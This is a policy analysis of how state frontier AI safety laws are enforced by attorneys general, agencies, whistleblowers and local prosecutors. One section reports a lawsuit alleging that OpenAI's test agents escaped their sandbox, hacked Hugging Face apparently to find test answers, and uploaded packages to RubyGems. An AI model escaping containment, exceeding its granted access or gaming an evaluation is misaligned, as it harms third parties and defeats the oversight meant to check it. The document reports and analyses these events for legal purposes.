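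| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
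| Who can write rules | Office of Emergency Services, but only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards | DIGIT, to implement any part of the law | No general power; the agency can accept equivalent federal standards |

### Who can sue

In California, a penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". The Illinois wording is "brought exclusively by the Attorney General". New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), is less explicit: "The attorney general may bring a civil action". But it names no other official and rules out private suits under the Act, so a court would probably also find that only the attorney general can sue. None of the three laws requires the attorney general to do so.

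Gaps in these clauses would limit even an active attorney general. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish some information about their models, but the penalties apply only to large developers. The clauses also don't mention injunctions, so an attorney general who wants a court to order a company to change its conduct may need another law, such as the UCL.

The laws don't explain how to count violations either. If a false safety statement stays on a company's website for 100 days, California's maximum could be $1 million for one violation or $100 million for 100. Counting it as one violation seems more likely, at least in New York and Illinois, because both legislatures set a separate penalty for each day a company fails to register and could have done the same for false statements. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. An attorney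 general who wants a serious penalty would therefore have to argue for a higher count, and a less interested successor could accept the lower one.

During drafting, legislators in California and New York reduced the information that goes to the attorney general but kept the attorney general's power to sue. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and let the attorney general adjust which companies the law covers. New York's original bill gave the attorney general access to companies' unredacted safety plans. The final version sends reports to the Department of Financial Services instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York also lowered the maximum penalty from the $10 million in the superseded text, which Counsel Stack's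 *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026) reproduces.

As a result, enforcement in these two states can fail at the agency that receives incident reports or at the attorney general's office. An attorney general who wants to sue may never hear about an incident unless the agency passes the report on. New York's office must "consider" sending reports to the attorney general, and California's may send them to appropriate state agencies. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring companies to report incidents directly to the attorney general.

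### What works without a lawsuit

The duties to publish information depend least on the attorney general. Anyone can see when a framework is missing, and once a company posts one on its website, researchers, customers and reporters can read it and compare it with those of other companies. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks before the law, so most would probably continue under an inactive attorney general.

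Similarly, New York and Illinois require large developers to register with a state agency, which publishes a list of those that have registered. Both agencies charge developers for the cost of administering the law, so the work doesn't depend entirely on the state budget.

The requirement to report incidents is much less secure, because nobody outside the company can easily notice a missing report. If an agency receives no reports for a year, either there were no incidents or the companies hid them. The reports are also exempt from public records laws in all three states. The agencies must publish summaries, but these are anonymized, so outsiders can't use them to check what a particular company reported.

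Starting in 2028, Illinois's independent audits should reveal some hidden violations. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the law's framework and transparency requirements, including the requirement that the developer follow its own framework. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The audit doesn't cover the section on incident reports, though an auditor might come across an unreported incident.

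An audit can uncover much of what an investigation would, and attorneys general in other states could read the published version. But only Illinois's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company refuses to hire an auditor or if the audit finds that the company ignored its own framework. Public criticism may make some companies comply, but it has less effect on those that think their customers don't care.

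How much an inactive attorney general would matter depends partly on how the laws are expected to work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organization, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If most of the laws' benefit comes from the information developers publish, much of it would continue even while the attorney general was not enforcing them.

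*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, puts more weight on checking. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and relying on government bodies to verify their claims. One of the report's 13 writers now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject but also have some stake in it.

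The two positions overlap, since Bailey also values transparency as a way to hold developers to their commitments, which someone has to do. Carnegie's emphasis on verification seems more persuasive for incident reports and internal risk assessments, which the public can't see. Bailey's argument is stronger for published frameworks.

### What New York's DIGIT office can do alone

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). DIGIT reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints, so a new attorney general can't close it or change its staff. In September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who had been head of compliance at an AI security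 company. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT has since opened registration.

DIGIT has more power than its counterparts in California and Illinois. It can write rules to implement the law and consider new reporting requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident. It reviews incident reports and can share them with other government bodies. It will recommend changes to the law in an annual report, starting in 2028.

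DIGIT's power to punish is much weaker. *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets it charge a company $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to register or to correct false registration information. DIGIT can also collect unpaid fees. A company that refused to register for a year would face $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1% of a large developer's revenue. The law also prohibits an unregistered large developer from operating a frontier model in New York, but it doesn't expressly let DIGIT shut one down.

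If a developer registers on time and then hides a serious incident, DIGIT can't fine it for that. DIGIT can ask questions, demand more information through a new rule and refer the matter to the attorney general. If the attorney general does nothing, the developer pays no penalty under the Act.

DIGIT might be able to use the registration form to enforce more of the law, because it can decide what information the form must contain. It could require companies to state that they have reported every critical safety incident. A company that lied would then have given false registration information, and DIGIT could fine it $1,000 a day until it corrected the statement. A company might argue in court that this goes beyond what the registration rule allows, and it is unclear who would win. The fine would be small, but the hearing could reveal the incident.

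DIGIT also depends on an election, in its case the governor's. New York elects its governor and attorney general on the same day, so a party could lose both offices in one bad year. A governor who dislikes the law could leave DIGIT understaffed or tell it not to write rules. DIGIT therefore protects the law best when only the attorney general changes.

StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal, not yet law, to give the state's regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models and to require audits by state-licensed auditors.

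### Whistleblowers' own claims

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a private right of action, which lets these employees sue the company without the attorney general's support.

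The law makes these suits easier to win. If a company fires a safety engineer who reported a hidden incident, she has to show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and the company can't suspend that order just by appealing.

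It is less clear what the engineer could recover. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), SB 53 limits her to an injunction and attorney's fees. But the law preserves remedies under other state laws, so she could probably claim damages under California's general whistleblower statute.

Her suit would be about how the company treated her. She can't use it to collect the $1 million penalty, and winning wouldn't necessarily force the company to report the incident. The case could still produce testimony and documents that embarrass the company or help another state. But she would have no grounds to sue if the company ignored her warning without retaliating against her.

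The protection also covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant or a software engineer on another team would have to rely on the general whistleblower statute. Illinois has similar protections and has extended its general whistleblower law to cover reports of violations. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but the New York attorney general has opened a reporting portal for technology workers. Reports made through the portal will have little effect if a later attorney general ignores them.

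### Local prosecutors in California

California's district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue under the UCL without the attorney general's permission. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court let a district attorney seek UCL penalties for violations outside the county. A single local prosecutor could therefore bring a case covering a company's conduct across the state.

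The UCL covers "unlawful" business practices, and a plaintiff can usually prove that a practice is unlawful by showing that the company broke another law. A district attorney might argue that a developer violated the UCL by breaking SB 53. The company would reply that only the attorney general may enforce SB 53.

The district attorney seems to have the better textual argument. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for "a civil penalty described in this section", which is SB 53's own penalty of up to $1 million. The UCL has a separate penalty of up to $2,500 per violation and allows injunctions. SB 53 also preserves "rights or remedies under existing law", and the UCL existed long before SB 53.

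Earlier cases give this reading some support. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that another law blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court allowed a UCL suit based on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed private parties' right to sue under that law. It did so partly because the banking law preserved state laws.

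The company could answer that neither case involved a statute with the word "only". If dozens of local prosecutors could sue over the same violations, the legislature would have gained little by choosing a single enforcer. SB 53 also overrides local rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A lawsuit under a state statute isn't a local rule, but a judge could read that clause as further evidence that the legislature wanted one statewide policy. No reported decision appears to have settled the question, and a local prosecutor who brought such a suit should expect an appeal.

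A prosecutor could avoid much of the dispute by suing over a misleading public statement. The UCL itself prohibits fraudulent business practices, so the prosecutor wouldn't need to prove a violation of SB 53. This would work best against a company that advertised a safety test it never performed, and would be of little use against one that failed to report an incident and said nothing about it in public.

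Local prosecutors would also have trouble getting evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services can send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list doesn't include local prosecutors, who can't get the reports through a public records request either. They would need a whistleblower, a news story or a company document. They would also need enough money and expertise to sue one of the richest companies in the world. Even then, they would have to prove 400 UCL violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53.

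New York and Illinois also preserve rights under other laws, so a false statement about safety could violate their consumer protection statutes as well. Suits under those statutes would depend on what the company said and whom it misled, and they would not enforce the duty to report incidents.

### Three states with similar laws

If one attorney general does nothing, another state's may still act. This gives less protection if the three offices are likely to become inactive at the same time.

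Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three states has a 30% chance of having an attorney general who won't enforce its law. If the chances are independent, there is a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) that none of them will enforce their laws. If the three always act alike, that chance is 30%. The middle row of the table is based on an even chance of either case.

| How the three offices behave | All three inactive | At least one inactive |
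|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Together half the time | 16.4% | 47.9% |
| Always together | 30% | 30% |

The second column matters because one state can't enforce another's statute. New York's attorney general can't sue a company for failing to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, because only California's attorney general can seek that penalty. If the offices act independently, they are very unlikely to all fail to enforce at once, but at least one state's law would go unenforced about two-thirds of the time.

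Because the laws differ, conduct that violates one state's law may comply with another's. Suppose that in March 2027 a developer discovers a critical safety incident and reports it to all three states ten days later. The developer has met California's 15-day deadline but missed the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. If the attorneys general of those two states do nothing, California can't penalize the delay.

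A suit in one state could still protect people elsewhere, because companies tend to use the same framework and safety practices across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three similar laws as a de facto national standard. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that the three states have about 20% of the US population and, by lawmakers' estimate, 40% of the country's AI market. If New York forced a company to follow its own framework, Californians would probably benefit, although California would collect no penalty.

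This kind of backup will be weaker before 2028, when the Illinois framework requirement takes effect. Until then, only California and New York can penalize a company for breaking its framework.

States could also help each other by sharing information. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already have. New York's law lets DIGIT send reports to other government bodies, so an attorney general in another state might learn about an incident that New York's attorney general had ignored. The other state's attorney general could still sue only over a violation of that state's law.

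The three offices' enforcement decisions are unlikely to be fully independent. Voters elect all three attorneys general in the same years, and Democrats now hold every office. The offices face the same companies and many of the same national arguments about AI. Federal action could also stop all three at once, whoever held the offices. Spangler notes that President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Local politics make the decisions more independent, since California has more AI companies to lose and New York has its own regulator. Still, the risk that all three fail to enforce is probably well above the figure that assumes independence, even if each state's own risk is lower than 30%.

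### Other ways to enforce the laws

California already uses a different model to enforce its privacy law. In 2020, voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which has a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. The agency can investigate and fine companies itself, and the attorney general can also sue, so no single election replaces everyone who can enforce the law.

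A similar AI board would be harder for a new attorney general to neutralize, but it would need expensive specialists and might have very few cases. Companies would also lobby the officials who appoint its members. SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put a Frontier Model Division under a Board of Frontier Models and required outside audits from 2028, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill left enforcement to the attorney general, so the board would not have solved the problem of an inactive attorney general.

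Legislators could instead let private people sue. An election can't remove every possible plaintiff, and lawyers who expect to be paid have a reason to keep pursuing cases. New York and Illinois both rejected this approach. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Illinois lawmakers added the restriction on private suits by amendment.

Lawmakers had some good reasons not to let residents sue under these laws. When a company sends a report late, it may be impossible to identify anyone it harmed. If any resident could sue, lawyers might bring weak cases in the hope of a quick settlement, and companies would respond by making their frameworks as vague as possible. Private suits fit better where someone has suffered a clear loss, and those people can often already sue under other laws.

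A smaller change would let the agency sue if the attorney general does not. DIGIT, for example, could refer a violation to the attorney general and bring its own case if six months passed without a suit. The attorney general would still be in charge of most cases but would find it harder to let one expire quietly. The change would help less if the governor also opposed the case.

### Leaving the decision to an elected attorney general

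The main argument for the present design is that someone has to decide which violations deserve a lawsuit, and voters can remove an attorney general who decides badly. Suppose a developer reports an incident after 80 hours instead of 72 because its engineers were busy containing it. The developer has broken New York's law, but a suit would do little good. It might lead other developers to look less hard for incidents, since the 72 hours begin only when they learn enough to suspect one.

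A new attorney general can also end a predecessor's weak case, as Ohio's did with the lead paint suit. Board members who keep their seats after an election might continue such a case for years. But part of the concern about unelected officials is that they may have broad powers, and an attorney general can have those too. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticized the 2025 bill for letting the attorney general decide which risks were "unreasonable". The current law has no such test, which makes the attorney general's discretion easier to defend.

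Voters are a weak check on inaction. They weigh many issues when choosing an attorney general, and few are likely to base their vote on how the office handled a single AI company. They also can't judge decisions they never hear about, such as quietly closing an investigation into a confidential incident report. An attorney general who can't run again, or who plans to leave, has even less to fear from voters.

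The courts don't correct this imbalance. A company can ask a judge to dismiss a bad case, but usually nobody can ask a judge to review an attorney general's decision to ignore a good one, and the time limit for suing continues to run. The argument about correcting bad cases is therefore sound, but it supports letting an attorney general drop a case more than it supports letting them drop it in secret.

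A legislature could address the secrecy without taking away the attorney general's discretion by requiring the office to publish each year how many reports of possible violations it received, how many investigations it opened and closed, and how many deadlines for suing had passed. The law could let the office withhold company names but require a short explanation for each closed case. It would probably survive a court challenge even in Wisconsin, whose Supreme Court accepted that the legislature could require reports on settlements.

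SB 53 already requires California's attorney general to publish, from January 2027, an annual summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. But the law doesn't require the office to review the reports it receives or to explain what it did about them. An attorney general who read none of them could comply by publishing an almost empty summary. The legislature could close that gap by requiring a count of every report the office receives, including unread ones.

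## How a change of office would affect AI enforcement in California and New York

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because its experimental models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. Bonta must leave office by January 2031, and a contested suit of this size can easily continue past that date. New York has no comparable suit yet, but its attorney general, Letitia James, has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. James's successor could disband that unit much more easily than Bonta's successor could drop the suit.

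### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, inside an isolated environment called a sandbox. The agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California alleges that about 700 agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents got into five customer datasets during an intrusion that lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

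Bonta had opened an investigation by early September and served a subpoena on September 30. He also announced that his office was monitoring the rest of the AI industry (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI less than seven weeks later.

In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept strict control over its tests, but removed safeguards from the models it was testing and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code, in May and June. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only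 27 incidents, but told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

In the suit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) by misleading people about its safety practices and endangering them. He also alleges a public nuisance, the theory Ohio had used against makers of lead paint. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. He is seeking another $2,500 per UCL violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

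The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face that way, the maximum would be $88 million. California has won large UCL penalties before by counting misleading statements. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000 deceptive communications at $1,250 each, and an appeals court upheld $302 million of the total in 2022.

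OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

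The complaint about being singled out is a weak legal defense, but it could persuade a later attorney general that the suit is unfair. Bonta may weaken that complaint by acting against other companies. In September he said his team was also watching Anthropic "very closely" (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

Bonta's formal investigation of OpenAI lasted about ten weeks, whereas New York investigated ExxonMobil for almost three years before suing. If Bonta left soon, his successor would inherit serious accusations and would still have to gather much of the evidence for them. The eight other lawyers listed on the complaint are all state employees, so no private firm working for a share of the recovery would press a successor to continue.

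### Where SB 53 fits

The complaint's title page lists the UCL and the state's public nuisance statute but not SB 53, and the remedies Bonta has announced do not include the penalty set by SB 53.

The state could still use SB 53 in the case through the UCL's ban on unlawful practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of the safety framework OpenAI published under SB 53, the same conduct could violate SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow that framework. The title page doesn't show whether the state will argue this.

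Bonta had good reason to rely mainly on older laws. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. SB 53's definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. A month after the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The UCL is much broader, and the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the statute's language as intentionally broad and sweeping. A new attorney general could withdraw that advisory, but doing so would not change the UCL.

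Because the case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law, it depends less on the attorney general. Local prosecutors can bring their own UCL suits, and local governments can sue over public nuisances.

It also affects how long the state has to act. A court might apply a one-year limit to SB 53's penalties, so a claim over the July 2026 attack could expire in July 2027, while Bonta is still in office. The state could bring the UCL claims until about July 2030. It can generally sue to end a continuing public nuisance no matter how long ago the nuisance began, so an attorney general elected in 2034 could still bring that claim if the dangerous testing were continuing.

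The disadvantage is that the suit may do little to establish what SB 53 means. A later attorney general who disliked SB 53 could never enforce it, without having to publicly drop an SB 53 case.

Private groups have started a UCL case that no attorney general controls. On November 12, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups want the companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). One of the groups' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026.

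This suit is a poor substitute for one brought by the state. Private plaintiffs cannot collect UCL penalties, and they must show that they lost money or property themselves, which is difficult for an advocacy group. A judge is also less likely to halt the development of AI models than to order one company to test them more carefully.

### How often the office changes hands

California and New York have each had four changes of attorney general since January 1999, and none changed which party held the office. The table leaves out people who briefly served as acting attorney general.

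| State | Attorneys general since January 1999 | Last cross-party handover |
|---|---|---|
| California | Bill Lockyer, Jerry Brown, Kamala Harris, Xavier Becerra, Rob Bonta (all D) | January 1999 |
| New York | Eliot Spitzer, Andrew Cuomo, Eric Schneiderman, Barbara Underwood, Letitia James (all D) | January 1999 |
| Illinois | Jim Ryan (R), Lisa Madigan (D), Kwame Raoul (D) | January 2003 |
| Texas | John Cornyn, Greg Abbott, Ken Paxton (all R) | January 1999, with another due in January 2027 |

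In November 2026, James and Raoul each won a third term and Bonta won a second full term, so none of the three states with frontier AI laws has a scheduled handover before January 2031.

Four changes in about 28 years is an average of one every seven years. If changes happen at random at that rate, the chance that a case lasting *t* years spans at least one is 1 − e^(−t/7), or 51% for a five-year case. Illinois has had only two changes in the same period, so the chance for a five-year case there is about 30%.

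The chance of a cross-party handover is harder to estimate because there are few examples. California, New York and Illinois have had ten handovers in total, one of them cross-party, which suggests a rate of one in ten. But the true rate for California and New York could be higher. Even if it were three in ten, there would be about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) that none of their eight handovers would be cross-party. The table shows both rates for a case in either state.

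| Length of case | Any change of attorney general | Change of party, if 1 in 10 handovers is cross-party | Change of party, if 3 in 10 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 years | 51% | 7% | 19% |
| 10 years | 76% | 13% | 35% |

The formula assumes that a handover is equally likely in any month and that the next 28 years will resemble the last 28. The first assumption is wrong, because most handovers follow elections. California also limits its attorneys general to two terms, so Bonta cannot run again in 2030.

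For the OpenAI suit, it is better to treat the handover scheduled for January 2031 as certain if the suit lasts beyond that month, and to estimate only the chance of an earlier vacancy. Three of the eight changes in California and New York happened mid-term, when Harris left for the US Senate, Becerra joined President Biden's cabinet, and Schneiderman resigned. At that rate, there is about a 20% chance that Bonta leaves before January 2031.

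The Johnson & Johnson case gives some idea of how long the OpenAI suit might take. Harris filed that case in May 2016, Becerra took it to trial in 2019, and Bonta's office defended the judgment on appeal until 2022. On the same schedule, the appeals court would rule on the OpenAI suit in late 2032, under a new attorney general.

A long period of one-party control is also only limited evidence that an office will stay with that party. By 2025, the attorney general's office in Texas, like those in California and New York, had not changed parties for more than 25 years. In 2026, Democrat Nathan Johnson won the Texas office.

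### Three possible successors in California

Suppose that Bonta's successor in 2031 is a Democrat who supports the suit but campaigned mainly on housing. The new attorney general would be unlikely to drop the suit, but might settle on weak terms to free lawyers for other work. OpenAI could offer promises that require little change from what it is already doing. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that after the attack OpenAI said it was creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring. A consent judgment that included those measures would still have some value, because a court could punish OpenAI for abandoning them. A settlement that also required outside inspections, or a full account of the 80 incidents, would be better evidence that the state had bargained hard.

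The career staff would probably resist a cheap settlement. California's deputy attorneys general are civil servants, and a successor can reassign them but cannot easily dismiss them. Same-party successors can carry a UCL suit through a trial and an appeal, as they did in the Johnson & Johnson case. But the state stood to collect a large payment in that case, and it may not in Bonta's suit.

A successor who thought the suit was wrong could do much more damage. This could be a Republican, or a Democrat who agreed with OpenAI that the state had singled it out. There are respectable arguments against the suit. A judge hearing a nuisance case would have to decide, without detailed rules from the legislature, how an AI company should test its models, and a poorly designed order might discourage companies from looking for dangerous behavior.

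The critic could dismiss the suit on their own until the trial began. If they did so in early 2031, the state could never again bring the UCL claims over the July 2026 attack, because those claims would have expired about six months earlier. San Francisco's city attorney would face the same deadline and could not wait for the result of the 2030 election. A separate local suit filed before July 2030 would be a useful precaution.

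The critic could do more lasting harm by settling. Local prosecutors and the attorney general both bring UCL suits in the name of the people of California, so OpenAI could argue that a release signed by the attorney general also ended the local prosecutors' claims. But if the court had already issued an injunction, the critic would need a judge's permission to cancel it.

Public opinion would give the case some protection. Bonta presented it as a matter of public safety in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), and if a successor dropped it, the public would blame them for any later attack. San Francisco would also have reason to object, because half of any UCL penalty goes to the county where the court enters judgment.

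An appointee could take over much sooner. If Bonta left in 2028, the governor would nominate a replacement, and either house of the legislature could reject the nominee. The appointee might owe their position to a governor who wanted good relations with AI companies. Legislators could ask the nominee about the suit before voting, but they could not enforce the answers after confirmation.

Recent appointees in the two states have not been timid. Becerra, Underwood and Bonta all first took office by appointment, and Underwood sued ExxonMobil five months after replacing Schneiderman. An appointee's mistake would also be easier to correct. If an appointee dismissed the OpenAI suit without prejudice in 2028, local prosecutors or a replacement attorney general would have until about July 2030 to refile the UCL claims.

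Given the record since 1999, the ally with other priorities is the most likely of the three possible successors. The suit would probably survive that handover, and the main uncertainty is how much the state would demand from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's promises of 2025

Bonta also has a power over OpenAI that depends even more on who holds the office. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reorganized so that a foundation controls a for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, reviewed the plan because they supervise charities.

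Bonta allowed the change after signing a binding agreement with OpenAI. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a separate statement of no objection. The commitments announced with it let the committee halt a model's release and required OpenAI's directors to put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. OpenAI also promised to give the attorney general advance notice of major governance changes.

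These promises are stronger than anything in SB 53, which does not let anyone block a release. But California's agreement is a contract with the state, not a court order, so a new attorney general could choose not to enforce it or agree to loosen its terms without asking a judge.

Very few other people could step in. Customers and members of the public generally cannot sue over how a charity is run, because the attorney general represents their interest. California's attorney general can authorize a private person to sue on the state's behalf, but an attorney general who doesn't want a case brought is unlikely to authorize one. The foundation's directors may have their own right to sue, though they would be challenging an organization they help run.

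Delaware provides the best backup because its attorney general can enforce the commitments made there even if California's does nothing, and the office did not change hands in November 2026. Delaware also has powers that California lacks over companies incorporated in Delaware. But Bonta's office has spent months investigating OpenAI's testing, and Delaware would have to repeat some of that work.

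The commitments also give a committee inside OpenAI the power to stop a release. An injunction in the suit might require OpenAI to isolate its tests better, but it probably wouldn't grant that power. A successor who negotiated one settlement covering both the suit and the 2025 agreement could give up the committee's power in return for a payment, so that power is one of the first terms to check in any settlement.

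### New York's new unit

James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, on November 17, 2026, the day after Bonta sued OpenAI. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It will also help enforce New York's laws on chatbots and on intimate images made with AI, propose new policies, and give technical help to the office's other investigations, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Its head is Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, which handles cases against businesses.

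StateScoop gives no headcount or budget for the unit. A team of three lawyers would struggle to supervise a few large AI developers while also handling chatbots, scams and privacy. James could borrow staff from other parts of the office, but a successor could return them to their old work just as easily.

The RAISE Act created DIGIT, but it does not protect ASSET. It makes the attorney general responsible for enforcement and has no rules on how the office organizes the work. New York law generally lets the attorney general appoint assistants and assign their duties, so a successor could close ASSET with an internal memo.

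| What a successor in New York might want | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Close ASSET, replace its head or move its lawyers | An internal decision |
| Require senior approval for every AI subpoena | An internal decision |
| Stop reviewing whistleblower reports | An instruction to staff, or simple neglect |
| Drop a suit after the company has answered | All parties' signatures or a judge's order |
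| Change what developers must report | A new law, or in some cases a DIGIT rule |
| Abolish DIGIT | A new law |

A successor could also use a memo to weaken enforcement without closing the unit. Suppose ASSET wants to send a subpoena after a developer reports an incident late. The memo could require approval from three senior officials, each of whom could take a month. The unit would still appear on the office's website, and the press would have no closure to report.

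New York's legislature has protected a unit in the attorney general's office before. In 2015 an executive order by Governor Andrew Cuomo gave the attorney general power to investigate certain killings by police. A 2020 law made that work permanent by creating the Office of Special Investigation. A new attorney general cannot abolish that office, but can choose its leaders and influence its size. A similar law for ASSET would be more useful if it also set a minimum budget or required an annual report on the unit's cases.

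ASSET's lawyers probably have less job security than their counterparts in California, because New York's attorney general can generally dismiss assistant attorneys general at will. But a successor would have good reason to keep them, because few lawyers understand both consumer protection and the testing of AI models, and technology companies can pay those who do far more than the state does.

Oklahoma's experience suggests that closing an enforcement unit has the most effect before the unit has filed any cases. Scott Pruitt closed the state's environmental unit, but the poultry suit was already in court and survived. ASSET has no RAISE Act cases because the Act is not yet in force. James's new term gives it four years to bring some. By January 2031, it could have a public record of lawsuits and court orders that a successor would have to deal with, or only unfinished investigations that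 the successor could end with a memo.

### Texas, Iowa and Kansas in January 2027

Texas will test some of this in a few weeks, when Johnson takes over from Republican Ken Paxton. The state's AI law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect in January 2026. Among other things, it prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It doesn't impose the reporting duties that SB 53 and the RAISE Act do.

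Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, except that state agencies can penalize people they license if the attorney general recommends it. Private parties cannot sue under the Act. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties reach $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $200,000 for one it could not, with additional daily penalties if a violation continues.

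Johnson will also inherit a suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Texas alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Like Bonta, Paxton relied on general consumer protection law. Johnson will probably continue the suit, because he has named consumer protection as a priority and the dismissals reported since the election mainly involve charities and health care providers.

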